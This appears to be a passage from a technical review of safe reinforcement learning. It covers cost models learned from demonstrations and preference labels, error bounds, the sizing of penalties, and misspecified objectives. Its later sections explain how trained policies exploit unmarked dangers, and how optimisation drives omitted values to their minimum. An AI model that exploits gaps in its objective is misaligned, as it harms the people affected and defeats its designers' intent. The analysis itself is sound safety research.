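SafeQIL reduced the cost on every task, by 30% to 92%. But its agents still averaged 29 to 70 violations per episode, while the human demonstrators had none. The agents' returns on Button and Push were negative, whereas a robot that never moved would score about zero. The Button result also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 73 over three training runs.

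VICRL, an older method that infers the constraint explicitly, did better than SafeQIL on Circle, with a cost of 5.49 and a similar return. Circle has only a simple boundary, which is probably easier to infer than a field of obstacles. On Goal, VICRL had a cost of 62.97, no better than the unconstrained version of the algorithm it builds on.

When Papadopoulos and Vouros used two, four and eight times as many demonstrations, nearly all the methods generally performed worse. They suspect that the demonstrator's habits changed between recording sessions, so the larger datasets contained different actions for very similar situations. If so, more demonstrations help only when they are consistent or when the learner can tell one style from another.

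SafeQIL penalises unfamiliarity, which is only a rough guide to danger. Its classifier cannot distinguish a place the demonstrator avoided from one the demonstrator had no reason to visit. Zhou and Li's learner had the same problem, except that SafeQIL errs towards caution.

### Comparisons and labels

Asking people to judge recorded behaviour has two advantages over asking them to demonstrate the task. The judges don't need to be able to do the task, and a half-trained agent produces plenty of failures for them to judge.

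Comparisons usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into probabilities of preference. If C(y) is the cost of an output y, the probability that a person judges y₁ more harmful than y₂ is

σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

A cost difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the costs until these probabilities fit the recorded judgements. Because only differences matter, adding 100 to every cost would leave the probabilities unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show which of two outputs is worse, but not whether either is acceptable.

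Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, solve this by also collecting labels. For each response from a language model, crowdworkers considered 14 categories of harm and labelled the response safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They also ranked pairs of responses by harmlessness. For a pair in which y_w is the more harmful response and y_l the less harmful one, the cost model's training loss is

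−log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l C(y_l)),

where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term concerns the ranking. The other two compare each response with an imaginary one exactly on the boundary of safety, whose cost is 0. Suppose the first response is harmful and the second harmless. Costs of 2 and −1 give a loss of about 0.49, and swapping the two costs raises it to 6.49.

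Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0. This is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they instead require the average cost plus a constant d, chosen by the designer, to be at most 0. Harmless responses have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. With d = 0, nine responses with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 8.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes successors that replace this average with a high-confidence guarantee or with the comparison of whole cost distributions discussed earlier. These methods constrain costs more strictly, but someone still has to train the cost model they depend on.

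### When one label covers many states

For a robot, the label has to cover a segment of behaviour, and the learner has to infer which part of it was dangerous. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) proposes a method called RLSF, in which an evaluator labels a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. RLSF then copies the segment's label to every state in it, and assigns a cost of 1 to states that appear more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

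Suppose a hallway appears in 100 segments, and in 60 of them the robot goes on to fall down the stairs. RLSF would mark the hallway as unsafe, even though nothing bad ever happens there. If the labels are accurate, it can't mark an unsafe state as safe, because every segment containing an unsafe state is labelled unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that if the feedback covers every state, a policy within the limit on the learned cost is also within the limit on the true cost. False alarms like the hallway are guaranteed to disappear only when each segment is a single state, which requires far more labels.

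Chirra and colleagues did use one label per state on Goal. With a cost limit of 40, RLSF had a return of 24.65 and a cost of 35.08, close to the 26.16 and 34.19 of the best agent trained with the true cost function. The learned cost function also worked without new feedback for a robot with a different body. But a script with access to the true costs supplied the labels, so the experiments don't show how RLSF performs when human labelers make mistakes.

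### A correct ranking with the wrong average

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue that a cost model can rank every run correctly and still badly underestimate the average cost. In many robot tasks, the true costs have a heavy tail, meaning a few runs are far worse than the rest. One accident tends to lead to another, because a robot that has just hit an obstacle is often still surrounded by obstacles.

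Suppose the cost limit is 40, and a policy has a cost of 30 in nine runs and 200 in the tenth. Its average cost is 47, which exceeds the limit. The nine ordinary runs are each 10 below the limit, or −10, and the bad run is 160 above it, or +160. Suppose a cost model gives each ordinary run −1 and the bad run +3. These values have the correct order and signs, but their average is −0.6, so the agent treats the policy as safe. If the values were proportional to the true differences from the limit, the bad run would be +16 and the average would be +0.7.

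Training does very little to move the bad run from 3 to 16, because at 3 the loss from its "unsafe" label is already down to 0.049. A comparison records that one run was worse than another, but not by how much. In principle, the size of the difference could be estimated from how often people agree, but a difference of 5 already predicts 99.3% agreement, so it would take an enormous number of judgements to tell 5 from 16.

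Li and colleagues change the loss for unsafe runs from −log σ(C) to

−log σ(C − δ),

where δ is a positive number. They call the range between 0 and δ a dead zone. It is no longer enough for an unsafe run to have a cost just above 0, because training keeps pushing it well past δ. At a cost of 3, the upward push is 0.05 with the standard loss and 0.12 with δ = 1. They also add a term that rewards the model for spreading its costs out, which gives the agent a clearer signal to learn from.

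They tested the method in Safety Gymnasium, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps and, in the navigation tasks, each collision adds 1 to the cost. In Goal, the robot must reach a series of targets. In Button, the hardest task, it must press the correct button while avoiding hazards, moving objects and the wrong buttons. The standard model below is Safe RLHF's cost model adapted to robots. Every result is an average over five training runs.

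| Source of the costs | Goal return | Goal cost (limit 20) | Button return | Button cost (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost function | 23.50 | 20.70 | 8.96 | 38.25 |
| Standard model | 24.26 | 26.97 | 9.01 | 50.78 |
| RLSF | 5.78 | 8.20 | −2.01 | 4.26 |
| Dead-zone model | 23.41 | 18.50 | 8.73 | 37.51 |

With the standard model, costs exceeded the limit by about a third on Goal and a quarter on Button. Yet the Button agent appeared safe by the model's estimate, with an average learned cost of −0.51 against a limit of 0. The standard model also classified Button runs slightly more accurately than the dead-zone model (82% against 80%), so a designer choosing between them by accuracy would have picked the one that led to costs over the limit.

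RLSF instead overestimated the average cost on Button, putting it at 78 when the true figure was about 4, and the agent became too cautious to do the task. Li and colleagues attribute this to long segments, which is consistent with the analysis by Chirra and colleagues, who got a much better result on Goal by labelling individual states. The table therefore mostly shows how coarse labels affect RLSF.

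On a walking task with a speed limit, the standard model also stayed within the cost limit of 5, at 4.91, and earned a higher return than the dead-zone model. But the dead-zone model was the only learned model that combined good returns with acceptable costs on both Goal and Button. It also kept costs within the limits in two driving simulations. In a small test with a language model of about a billion parameters, the dead-zone model's win rate for harmlessness was 82.1%, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF, as judged by another language model.

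### How much the dead zone can fix

Li and colleagues prove that their loss gives every unsafe run a higher cost than the standard loss would, which they describe as a heavier tail. Their proof treats each run's cost separately. Under that assumption, the dead zone adds at most δ to a run's cost, because their loss pushes a run at C + δ exactly as hard as the standard loss pushes a run at C. The dead zone can add as much to the cost of a run that barely breaks the limit as to the cost of a catastrophic one.

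In the ten-run example, δ = 1 would move the bad run from 3 to at most 4 and the average to at most −0.5, so the policy would still pass. It would take a δ above 6 to make it fail. The dead zone corrects the average by raising all the unsafe runs together, and the right δ depends on how bad the tail is, which the labels don't show.

The choice of δ made a large difference in their experiments. On Goal, the true cost was 28.05 with δ = 0, 27.46 with δ = 0.1, 18.50 with δ = 1 and 16.49 with δ = 2. The researchers could tell that 1 looks best because they could see the true costs, which a designer who needs this method can't see.

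The method adjusts δ automatically while the policy trains, by comparing the share of runs that the model classifies as unsafe with the share labeled unsafe. This would change nothing in the ten-run example, because both shares are already one in ten. The adjustment corrects only the number of unsafe runs, and the problem in that example was their size.

The conditions were also favourable. Of the 20,000 queries allowed per task, 18,000 used runs from an agent trained with the true cost function, and a program generated the labels from the true costs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume feedback without noise or inconsistency. In an appendix, they add errors to the labels and measure the Wasserstein distance between the learned and true cost distributions. On Goal, with no errors, the distance was 16.8 for their model and 42.7 for the standard one. With 10% errors, the distances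 were 36.8 and 60.1. With 30% errors, they were 82.8 and 79.6, so their model no longer had an advantage. They don't report whether the agents trained with noisy labels stayed within the limit.

### The agent's own uncertainty

Shahrooei and Baheri's 2025 method treats an action as risky if the agent's estimate of that action's value is unstable, so it needs neither experts nor labels.

In each state, the agent has a current value for every action and a set of target values based on its latest experience. The method rescales each set so that it adds up to 1, and computes the cheapest transport plan from the current shares to the target shares. The risk indicator of an action a is

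U(s, a) = |share leaving a − share arriving at a| / W,

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) − βU(s, a), where β determines how much risk matters. In Shahrooei and Baheri's example, one action has a value of 0.4 and an indicator of 0.62, and another has a value of 0.3 and an indicator of 0.37. With β = 0.5, their scores are 0.09 and 0.115, so the agent takes the second action.

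In the numerator, the share leaving an action minus the share arriving there equals the action's current share minus its target share, whatever the transport plan. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so an action that turns out better than expected looks as risky as one that turns out worse by the same amount. If there are only two actions, one share rises by as much as the other falls, so both actions have the same indicator and the method can't change the choice between them.

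Dividing by W can also hide how large the changes are. If W uses plain distance, halving all the changes in a state also halves W, so the indicators stay the same (apart from the effect of a smoothing term that Shahrooei and Baheri add to speed up the calculation). A state where the values have almost settled can therefore have the same indicators as one where they are still changing a lot.

### Unpredictable isn't the same as dangerous

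A harmless action can also be unpredictable, unlike the forklifts on a timetable, which were dangerous but predictable. If the amount of dirt in one room changes every day, the value of cleaning it keeps changing too, and the method makes the robot less likely to go there.

One of Shahrooei and Baheri's tests comes close to this. In a 10 × 10 grid, an ordinary move has a reward of −1, while a move onto a slippery square has a random reward between −12 and 10. If all values in that range are equally likely, the average is also −1, so a designer would avoid slippery squares only out of a dislike of variation. Their agent visited these squares less often than standard Q-learning did and had a higher return, −12.04 against −13.38. The higher return probably came from shorter routes or fewer collisions with walls, since avoiding slippery squares does not itself raise the average reward.

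The cliff experiment is better evidence, because falling off the cliff is a real failure. In its easier version, the agent fell about 22 times on average, compared with 61 for Q-learning and 73 for SARSA, the algorithm the method builds on. This suggests that unstable values can be a useful warning while the agent is still learning. But every fall carries the same 49-point penalty, which the designer wrote into the reward. Once the agent has learned to expect this penalty, a fall is no longer a surprise, and the penalty itself keeps the agent away from the edge.

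The method helped much less when the agent couldn't see the obstacles. A simulated rover had 2,663 collisions instead of 2,806 in the easiest version of that task, and 8,948 instead of 9,039 in a harder one. On a larger map, the two counts were identical.

According to Shahrooei and Baheri's theorem, an agent spends less time in hazardous states when β is large enough. The theorem has no condition on which states are hazardous, so it would have to hold for any set of states and also for all the remaining states. The agent would then spend less time in both, which is impossible because the shares of time must add up to 1.

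So the theorem depends entirely on the proof's assumption that hazardous states keep producing large corrections. This assumption is plausible for a hazard with random consequences, because each new result differs from the average. It fails for a hazard that always does the same harm, because the corrections shrink as the agent learns. A very large β can even make matters worse, because differences in U then outweigh the designer's penalty for falling, which is part of Q.

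### What the designer still chooses

When risk is learned from people's labels, those labels still depend on a threshold. On Button, the simulated rater labeled a run safe if its cost was at most 40. To do the same, a human rater would have to consistently accept runs with 39 collisions and reject runs with 41, without being told the threshold. If the designer does state it, part of the risk assignment is written down. The choice of raters also matters, because people disagree about where the threshold should be.

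The designer also decides what the experts and raters get to see. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging on a motorway, where the safe gap depends on speed, traffic and weather. Demonstrations recorded only on dry roads don't show what gap is safe on wet ones. Dai and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by having researchers attack the model from the second round of training onwards and adding the prompts that exposed new weaknesses, though this only covers weaknesses the attackers think of.

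The form of the cost model limits which risks it can learn, regardless of the data. RLSF gives each state and action a cost of either 0 or 1, so a scratch and a serious crash count the same. A model that adds up separate costs for each step can't represent harm that depends on the order of events, unless the state includes enough of the history. Liu and colleagues describe cost functions that score a whole trajectory, which removes this limit but makes it harder to tell which step caused the harm.

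Shahrooei and Baheri's method needs no demonstrations or raters, but the designer still chooses β and the reward. In the cliff experiment, the reward includes a 49-point penalty for falling, so the designer has already marked the cliff as dangerous.

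## How does an error in the risk assignment reach the policy?

An error in the risk assignment matters only if it changes what the agent does. The same error can be harmless or disastrous, depending on how often the agent's policy visits the misjudged states and what alternatives the agent has.

### Kinds of error

Suppose the designer of the cleaning robot writes a cost function. If the designer forgets the stairs, the function omits a hazard, and if it assigns a cost to a harmless hallway, it creates a false alarm. The cost can also have the wrong magnitude, such as 2 for a fall that should be assigned 200. Finally, the danger can depend on a feature that the agent can't represent, such as whether the top step is wet.

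*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), a study of badly chosen rewards, describes another error that can cause several of these at once. It calls an error "ontological" when the designer measures a different quantity to capture the same concept. For instance, Shahrooei and Baheri's grid uses nearness to a wall to represent the danger of collision, which would miss a hazard in the middle of an open floor.

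*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang et al.) distinguishes a hazard that is missing from the specification from one that is specified but underestimated. Suppose the penalty for a fall is 400 and a robot has a 1% chance of falling each time it passes the stairs, so the expected penalty per pass is 4. The robot would calculate 2 if its learned model estimated the chance at 0.5%, and 0 if the designer forgot to include falls. It may behave identically in both cases, but more experience of falls would correct only the underestimate.

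Learning algorithms can also underestimate a cost that the designer specified correctly. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and the agent's estimate of each is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 12 a quarter of the time and 8 otherwise, so it averages 9. An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated cost will therefore tend to treat that action as safer than it is. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared estimated costs with averages over 1,000 episodes and found that two standard algorithms consistently underestimated costs during training.

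*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that an agent can't learn to act differently in two situations it can't tell apart, however long it trains. Sometimes the agent's sensors miss the feature that distinguishes the situations. In other cases the agent discards that feature when compressing its observations, perhaps because it never affected the reward. Wang and colleagues warn that a feature can be irrelevant to reward and still matter for safety.

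### Errors count in proportion to visits

For a cost function, it is easy to calculate how much an error matters under a given policy. Let c(s) be the true cost of a state, ĉ(s) the cost used in training, and ρ(s) the policy's occupancy measure. The policy's true average cost exceeds its apparent average cost by

Σ ρ(s) [c(s) − ĉ(s)].

This is an average per step, and dividing it by 1 − γ gives the error in the total discounted cost.

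Suppose the designer leaves out a cost of 100 for a state that the robot visits 0.1% of the time. The cost function then understates the average cost by 0.1, which a tester might reasonably ignore. If training then raises the robot's visits to 30%, the average is understated by 30, even though the cost function hasn't changed.

A check made under the old policy therefore doesn't carry over to a new one. The tester may not even have seen the problem, since 1,000 independent observations of the old policy would have a 37% chance of missing the state.

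*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures this kind of shift with concentrability. This is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the new policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the old data. Here it is at least 300. If it is exactly 300, an average error size of 0.1 under the old policy can become as much as 30 under the new one. If the new policy visits a state that the old one never reached, the ratio is infinite and the old check gives no information about the error in that state.

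Errors of opposite sign can also cancel out in the formula. If the robot visits two states equally often, a false alarm of 100 in one offsets a missing cost of 100 in the other. The policy's average cost then looks right, even though the robot has a reason to avoid the wrong state. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) avoids this by averaging the absolute error, again weighted by how often the policy visits each state.

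### A bound for risk distributions

With a risk distribution, there is a limit on the loss that doesn't depend on visits, as long as the ground cost is plain distance. Let P be the correct risk distribution and Q the one used in training. Transport cost then obeys the triangle inequality, so for any policy π,

D(P_π, P) ≤ D(P_π, Q) + D(Q, P),

and the same holds with P and Q exchanged. Replacing P with Q therefore changes any policy's score, its expected return minus λ times its transport cost, by at most λD(P, Q).

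Training picks the policy with the best score under Q. That score may be too high by up to λD(P, Q), and the score of the policy that is really best may be too low by the same amount. The chosen policy can therefore fall short of the best one by at most

2λ D(P, Q),

when both are scored with the correct distribution.

Reversing the cautious target from earlier, (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), gives (0.10, 0.40, 0.50). The absolute differences between their entries add up to 0.8, so with λ = 3 the loss from using the reversed target can't exceed 4.8. Under the reversed target, the bold policy scores 1.15 and the timid one −1.42, so the bold policy would be chosen. Its score under the correct target is only 0.25, compared with 0.98 for the timid policy, so the actual loss is 0.73.

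This bound gives little assurance of safety, because it measures error by distance rather than harm. Suppose the centre square of an empty 15 × 15 grid contains an open shaft, and the expert gives it a safety value of 1 instead of 0. The square holds only about 0.5% of the target probability, so the correct and incorrect distributions are about 0.027 apart. With λ = 1, the bound limits the loss in score to 0.054. But the shaft barely affects this score, so somebody can still fall down it even when the loss is small. Moving 10% of the target probability from one safe corner to another 14 squares away would produce a distance of 1.4, about 50 times as much, without putting anyone in danger.

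The policy used for comparison may also be dangerous. In the warehouse, the robot favoured under the correct target wandered across the forklift lane, and the bound only limits how much worse the chosen policy can score than that robot.

Baheri's squared distance needs a different bound because it does not satisfy the triangle inequality. If L is the greatest distance between any two states, moving a target point by a distance h changes its squared distance from any state by at most 2Lh. The loss is then at most 4λL times the transport cost between P and Q, computed with the unsquared distance. For the backwards target, this bound is 6.4λ, compared with 1.6λ for the unsquared distance. For the shaft, it is about 2.1λ, compared with 0.054λ. The increase is larger for the shaft because L is nearly 20 on that grid.

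An error in a risk distribution also changes the target for states that the expert judged correctly, because the shares must sum to 1. In a cost function, wrongly marking one state as dangerous doesn't change the costs of the others. Suppose the safety values of the three squares are 5, 4 and 1, which give the cautious target (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). If the expert wrongly lowers the left square's value to 0, the target becomes (0, 0.8, 0.2). The share for the top of the stairs doubles, although its safety value is the same.

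### Why a penalty of 2 can work no better than none

Both bounds shrink smoothly as the error shrinks, but behaviour usually doesn't change smoothly. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a safe route of six steps or by a route of three steps that passes through a hazard. Each step costs 1, and the designer sets a penalty for crossing the hazard. (There is no discounting.)

| Penalty | Total on the hazardous route | Total on the safe route | Best route | Crossings by a slightly random agent |
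|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −6 | Hazardous | 95% |
| 2 | −5 | −6 | Hazardous | 73% |
| 4 | −7 | −6 | Safe | 27% |
| 100 | −103 | −6 | Safe | Almost never |

An agent that always takes the best route crosses the hazard whenever the penalty is below 3, so an error in the penalty changes its behaviour only if it moves the penalty across 3. Writing 4 when the correct penalty is 100 has no effect on the route, but writing 2.9 instead of 3.1 sends the robot through the hazard on every trip.

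Wang and colleagues call a model error "decision-critical" if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plan the agent selects or whether a plan counts as feasible. The idea also applies to risk assignments, so a designer should ask how far a penalty is from the value at which the agent's choice would switch. That value depends on the task as well as the danger. If someone blocks the safe route and the detour grows to ten steps, a penalty of 4 is no longer enough.

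The last column of the table describes an agent that chooses between the routes at random, with odds that depend on the difference in their totals. Its behaviour changes gradually as the penalty rises, and it is much safer at a penalty of 100 than at 4. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studies agents that are rewarded for keeping some randomness in their behaviour. It proves that a large enough penalty makes such an agent as close to safe as the designer wants, but not completely safe.

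At the switching point, the penalty does not determine which behaviour is optimal. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the designer tolerates some risk, and the agent should take a dangerous action with probability 0.1. This behaviour is optimal only if the penalty is 10, but at 10 every other probability from 0 to 1 is optimal too. A fixed penalty alone is therefore a poor way to specify a small amount of risk.

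It is harder to predict when the policy will switch routes if the agent can't represent a feature that affects the risk. Suppose crossing a step costs 3 and the safe route costs 6. The step is wet on 10% of trips, and crossing it then adds harm of 20. A robot that could see the water would take the safe route only when the step was wet, for an average total cost of 3.3. A robot that can't see it experiences an average penalty of 2, so it always crosses, at an average total cost of 5. If the harm when wet is 40, the average penalty rises to 4 and the robot always takes the safe route, at a cost of 6. The missing feature has the same effect as a missing hazard in the first case, and as a false alarm on nine trips out of ten in the second.

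Many algorithms adjust the penalty weight automatically to keep the average cost within a limit, but this adjustment can also turn the penalty on or off abruptly. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a fixed policy, the weight that solves the adjustment problem is zero until the average cost passes the limit, and then jumps to its maximum. Practical algorithms change the weight in steps, but an underestimated cost can still keep it at zero. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' standard cost model, whose estimate stayed below the limit while the true cost was well above it.

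An agent's behaviour can also change suddenly once it becomes capable enough. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested nine faulty rewards and found such changes with four of them. In the route example, an agent too weak to find the shortcut would be safe with any penalty, so testing it wouldn't reveal that the penalty was too small.

### How large is large enough?

In theory, every penalty above the switching point works equally well, so a designer might simply choose an enormous one. Massiani and colleagues assume, as Thomas and colleagues did, that an unavoidable failure happens within a fixed time. They prove that under this assumption, every optimal policy avoids failure whenever possible once the penalty exceeds some finite value, and that larger penalties don't make the policy any worse at its task.

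The required penalty can be very large if the agent discounts heavily. With γ = 0.9, a penalty that arrives 20 steps after the decision has 12% of its full weight, so it must be about 8 times as large to have the same effect as an immediate one. After 50 steps, it must be nearly 200 times as large. A designer who lowers γ to speed up training could therefore make a previously sufficient penalty too small without changing the risk assignment.

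Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that is enough whatever the task rewards are. Their method applies when entering an unsafe state ends the episode. They set the reward for entering it to

min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) D / C },

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. D is the longest expected time to finish under any policy that is sure to finish. C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. They define it as the smallest difference between any two policies, although they presumably mean the smallest difference above zero, since two policies can be equally safe.

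In the simplest example, the safe goal is two steps away, each step has a reward of −1, and a shorter path ends in an unsafe state. With no randomness, C is 1 and the formula gives −2. An agent that receives −1 for the unsafe state goes straight there, while one that receives anything below −2 goes to the goal.

Suppose the hazard in the route example ends the episode on the third step. The robot takes the safe route if the reward for entering the hazard is below −4. If ordinary rewards can range from −1 to 0, the formula gives −6. The extra margin covers other tasks, such as one where the steps towards the hazard have a reward of 0. Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that any weaker penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for every task, but −5 is enough in this example. Their formula is better understood as giving a penalty that is safe across a range of tasks.

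D and C are hard to measure, so in practice the agent uses the gap between the lowest and highest values it has estimated so far. On a simulated robot task where any collision ended the episode, it had far fewer failures than two constrained algorithms with a cost limit of zero. Its returns were also lower, partly because the reward encouraged moving directly towards the goal.

ROSARL addresses errors in the size of the penalty, but the designer still has to say which states are unsafe, and the method treats them all as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues give the example of a broken vase and an injured baby, which should not carry the same penalty.

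Very large penalties also hinder learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that on a grid with lava, small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried eight fixed penalty weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and looked for the largest that kept the return above 75% of its unpenalised level. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, no weight met this threshold, not even 0.3. In theory, a large penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but a real agent may never find that policy.

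### Charging for more than the harm

Where the designer places the costs can matter as much as their size. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) trained two standard constrained algorithms on simulated robots, with costs charged only when the robot violated a constraint. Neither algorithm eliminated violations, even with a cost limit of zero, and both kept oscillating around the limit.

He and colleagues first tried stricter limits. A limit of −1 is impossible to meet when costs can't be negative, so it forces one of the algorithms, CPO, to optimize only for safety. CPO then stopped violating the constraint but did much worse at its task. The other algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, behaved much as it had with a limit of zero.

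They then changed the cost function to add a cost for every step that took the robot closer to the nearest hazard. PPO-Lagrangian nearly eliminated violations and still achieved a good return, while CPO eliminated them but lost much of its return. When the function also subtracted cost for steps away from the hazard, neither algorithm reached zero violations. The subtractions could offset the additions, so a robot could approach a hazard and stay within its cost limit.

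AutoCost automates the search for a cost function. It starts with 50 random candidates, each a small neural network with 41 parameters, adds each one to the original cost, and trains agents on the result. It keeps the 10% whose agents commit the fewest true violations and changes them randomly to produce the next generation. Once enough candidates achieve zero violations, it selects for return instead.

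The cost function it found penalizes the robot for being next to a hazard. With this addition, both algorithms reached zero violations on the original task and on three variations with a different goal or type of obstacle. It also worked for a car-like robot, but only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations with a four-legged one. Returns were generally lower than without the added cost.

This result need not contradict Massiani and colleagues' proof that a penalty on failure alone is enough, because the proof covers optimal policies in a system without randomness, while He and colleagues trained neural networks on a limited number of samples. As violations become rare, a cost applied only on violation gives the agent less and less to learn from, but a cost applied near the hazard still lets it learn from close calls.

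The cost function that describes harm most accurately is therefore not always the best one for training. Penalizing the harmless squares beside a hazard can help because it marks where an imperfect agent is likely to slip. Gao and colleagues similarly had the agent remember unsafe states and penalized it for visiting states like them, which significantly reduced violations during training.

AutoCost needs a correct measure of violations because it uses that measure to choose between candidate cost functions. If the designer forgot a hazard, the search would not select for cost functions that penalize it.

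### What false alarms cost

False alarms make the agent more cautious, which usually reduces its return. An experiment by He and colleagues compared their cost function with a hand-written one that penalized a zone three times the normal size. Both eliminated violations, but the hand-written function led to a much lower return.

*OSIL* (2026) shows a similar pattern with a cost function learned from recorded behaviour. On two navigation tasks, agents using the learned cost had few violations but earned less reward than agents using the true cost. An overly strict limit has the same effect as exaggerated costs. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), tightening the limit from 40 to 5 cut the normalised reward from 0.53 to 0.25 on one task and from 0.65 to 0.49 on another. If a limit of 40 had been acceptable, the designer would have given up about half the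 reward on the first task unnecessarily.

False alarms can also make an agent less safe. Suppose the three-step route is harmless, but the designer gives it a penalty of 5. The six-step route passes a staircase that the designer failed to mark, where the expected harm is 20. Without the penalty, the robot would take the short route, and the failure to mark the stairs would have no consequences. Because of the penalty, it takes the long route and passes the stairs on every trip.

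Enough false alarms can make a task impossible. If a doorway is 1 metre wide with a hazard on each side, a safety margin of 0.6 metres around each hazard covers the whole opening. If the cost limit is zero, the robot can then meet it only by staying where it is.

The designer may respond to a stuck robot by lowering the weight on all the penalties, which weakens the correct ones too. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 12, and both routes to it pass through the doorway, which has a false penalty of 12. The safe route still takes six steps, and the three-step route still crosses a real hazard, now with a penalty of 4. At full weight, the robot stays at home. It prefers the safe route to the short one only if the weight is above 0.75, but at that weight the doorway penalty is 9 and the safe route is worth only 6 before penalties, so the robot still doesn't leave. No weight gets it to the goal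 safely, and at a weight of 0.4 it goes through the hazard.

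## Can a policy exploit what the designer left out?

Training shifts an agent's visits toward states that lead to more reward. If a rewarding path passes through a dangerous state that the designer did not mark, training will tend to produce a policy that takes that path.

A policy exploits a gap in the risk assignment if training selected it because of the gap. If the designer had marked the danger correctly, the same training would have produced a safer policy. The agent doesn't have to know about the danger or intend any harm. For example, a robot exploits the gap if it learns to cut past an unmarked shaft because that route is the quickest, but not if it falls down the shaft while exploring at random.

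### Errors that attract the agent

Suppose 100 routes cross a warehouse, and only the ten fastest pass close to moving machinery. The designer forbids nine of these and misses the tenth. A robot that picks one of the remaining 91 routes at random takes the dangerous one about 1.1% of the time, compared with 10% if the designer had forbidden nothing. A robot that picks the fastest permitted route passes the machinery on every trip, as it would if nothing were forbidden.

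The omission matters this much only because the dangerous routes here are also fast. If the machinery stood beside ten random routes, the fastest permitted route would be the missed one only 1.1% of the time. The robot would never take the missed route if it were the slowest. Forbidding a safe route by mistake usually does little damage, since the robot takes the next fastest. But dangerous behavior often earns more reward, because being careful takes time.

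Gao and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in learned cost estimates. States with underestimated costs look safe and attract a reward-seeking agent. Overestimates spread less because the policy tends to avoid actions that seem costly. Experience can correct an underestimate, but it can't add a danger that is missing from the cost function.

A larger penalty can't make up for a danger that the cost model leaves out. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and an allowed cost of zero. The safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the unsafe one has a reward and cost of 1. The learned cost model had no examples of the harm in its training data, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both. The algorithm measures the real violations and keeps raising the penalty weight, but the weight multiplies a predicted cost of 0. Even at a weight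 of a million, the unsafe action scores 1 and the safe action scores 0. Monitoring detects the problem, but the policy stays unsafe until somebody corrects the cost model.

### What happens to things the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies omission in a general model. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine improves that objective as far as it can.

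Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of their four values can't add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1, diversity and well-being both start at 7, and the objective includes only revenue and engagement.

| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | True value |
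|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, while the true value rises to 20 and then falls below its starting value. A designer who checked the system midway would conclude that the objective works well.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the designer included. They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. Moving the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, the loss stops at 14.1 because pushing an attribute below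 zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

This model applies to safety when safety conflicts with the task. If keeping its distance from people takes time, a robot rewarded only for speed will pass as close to them as its surroundings allow. The theorem doesn't apply if the robot can keep its distance without losing time, because it then gains nothing by coming closer. The theorem also assumes that the machine optimises fully, which real training may not achieve.

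One remedy is to change the objective as the situation changes. At the start of the example, a little more revenue is worth far more than the diversity it displaces, but once both reach 5, the two are worth the same. A person who stops the system at that point keeps the whole gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates of this kind can guarantee improvement, provided the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. If the machine might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

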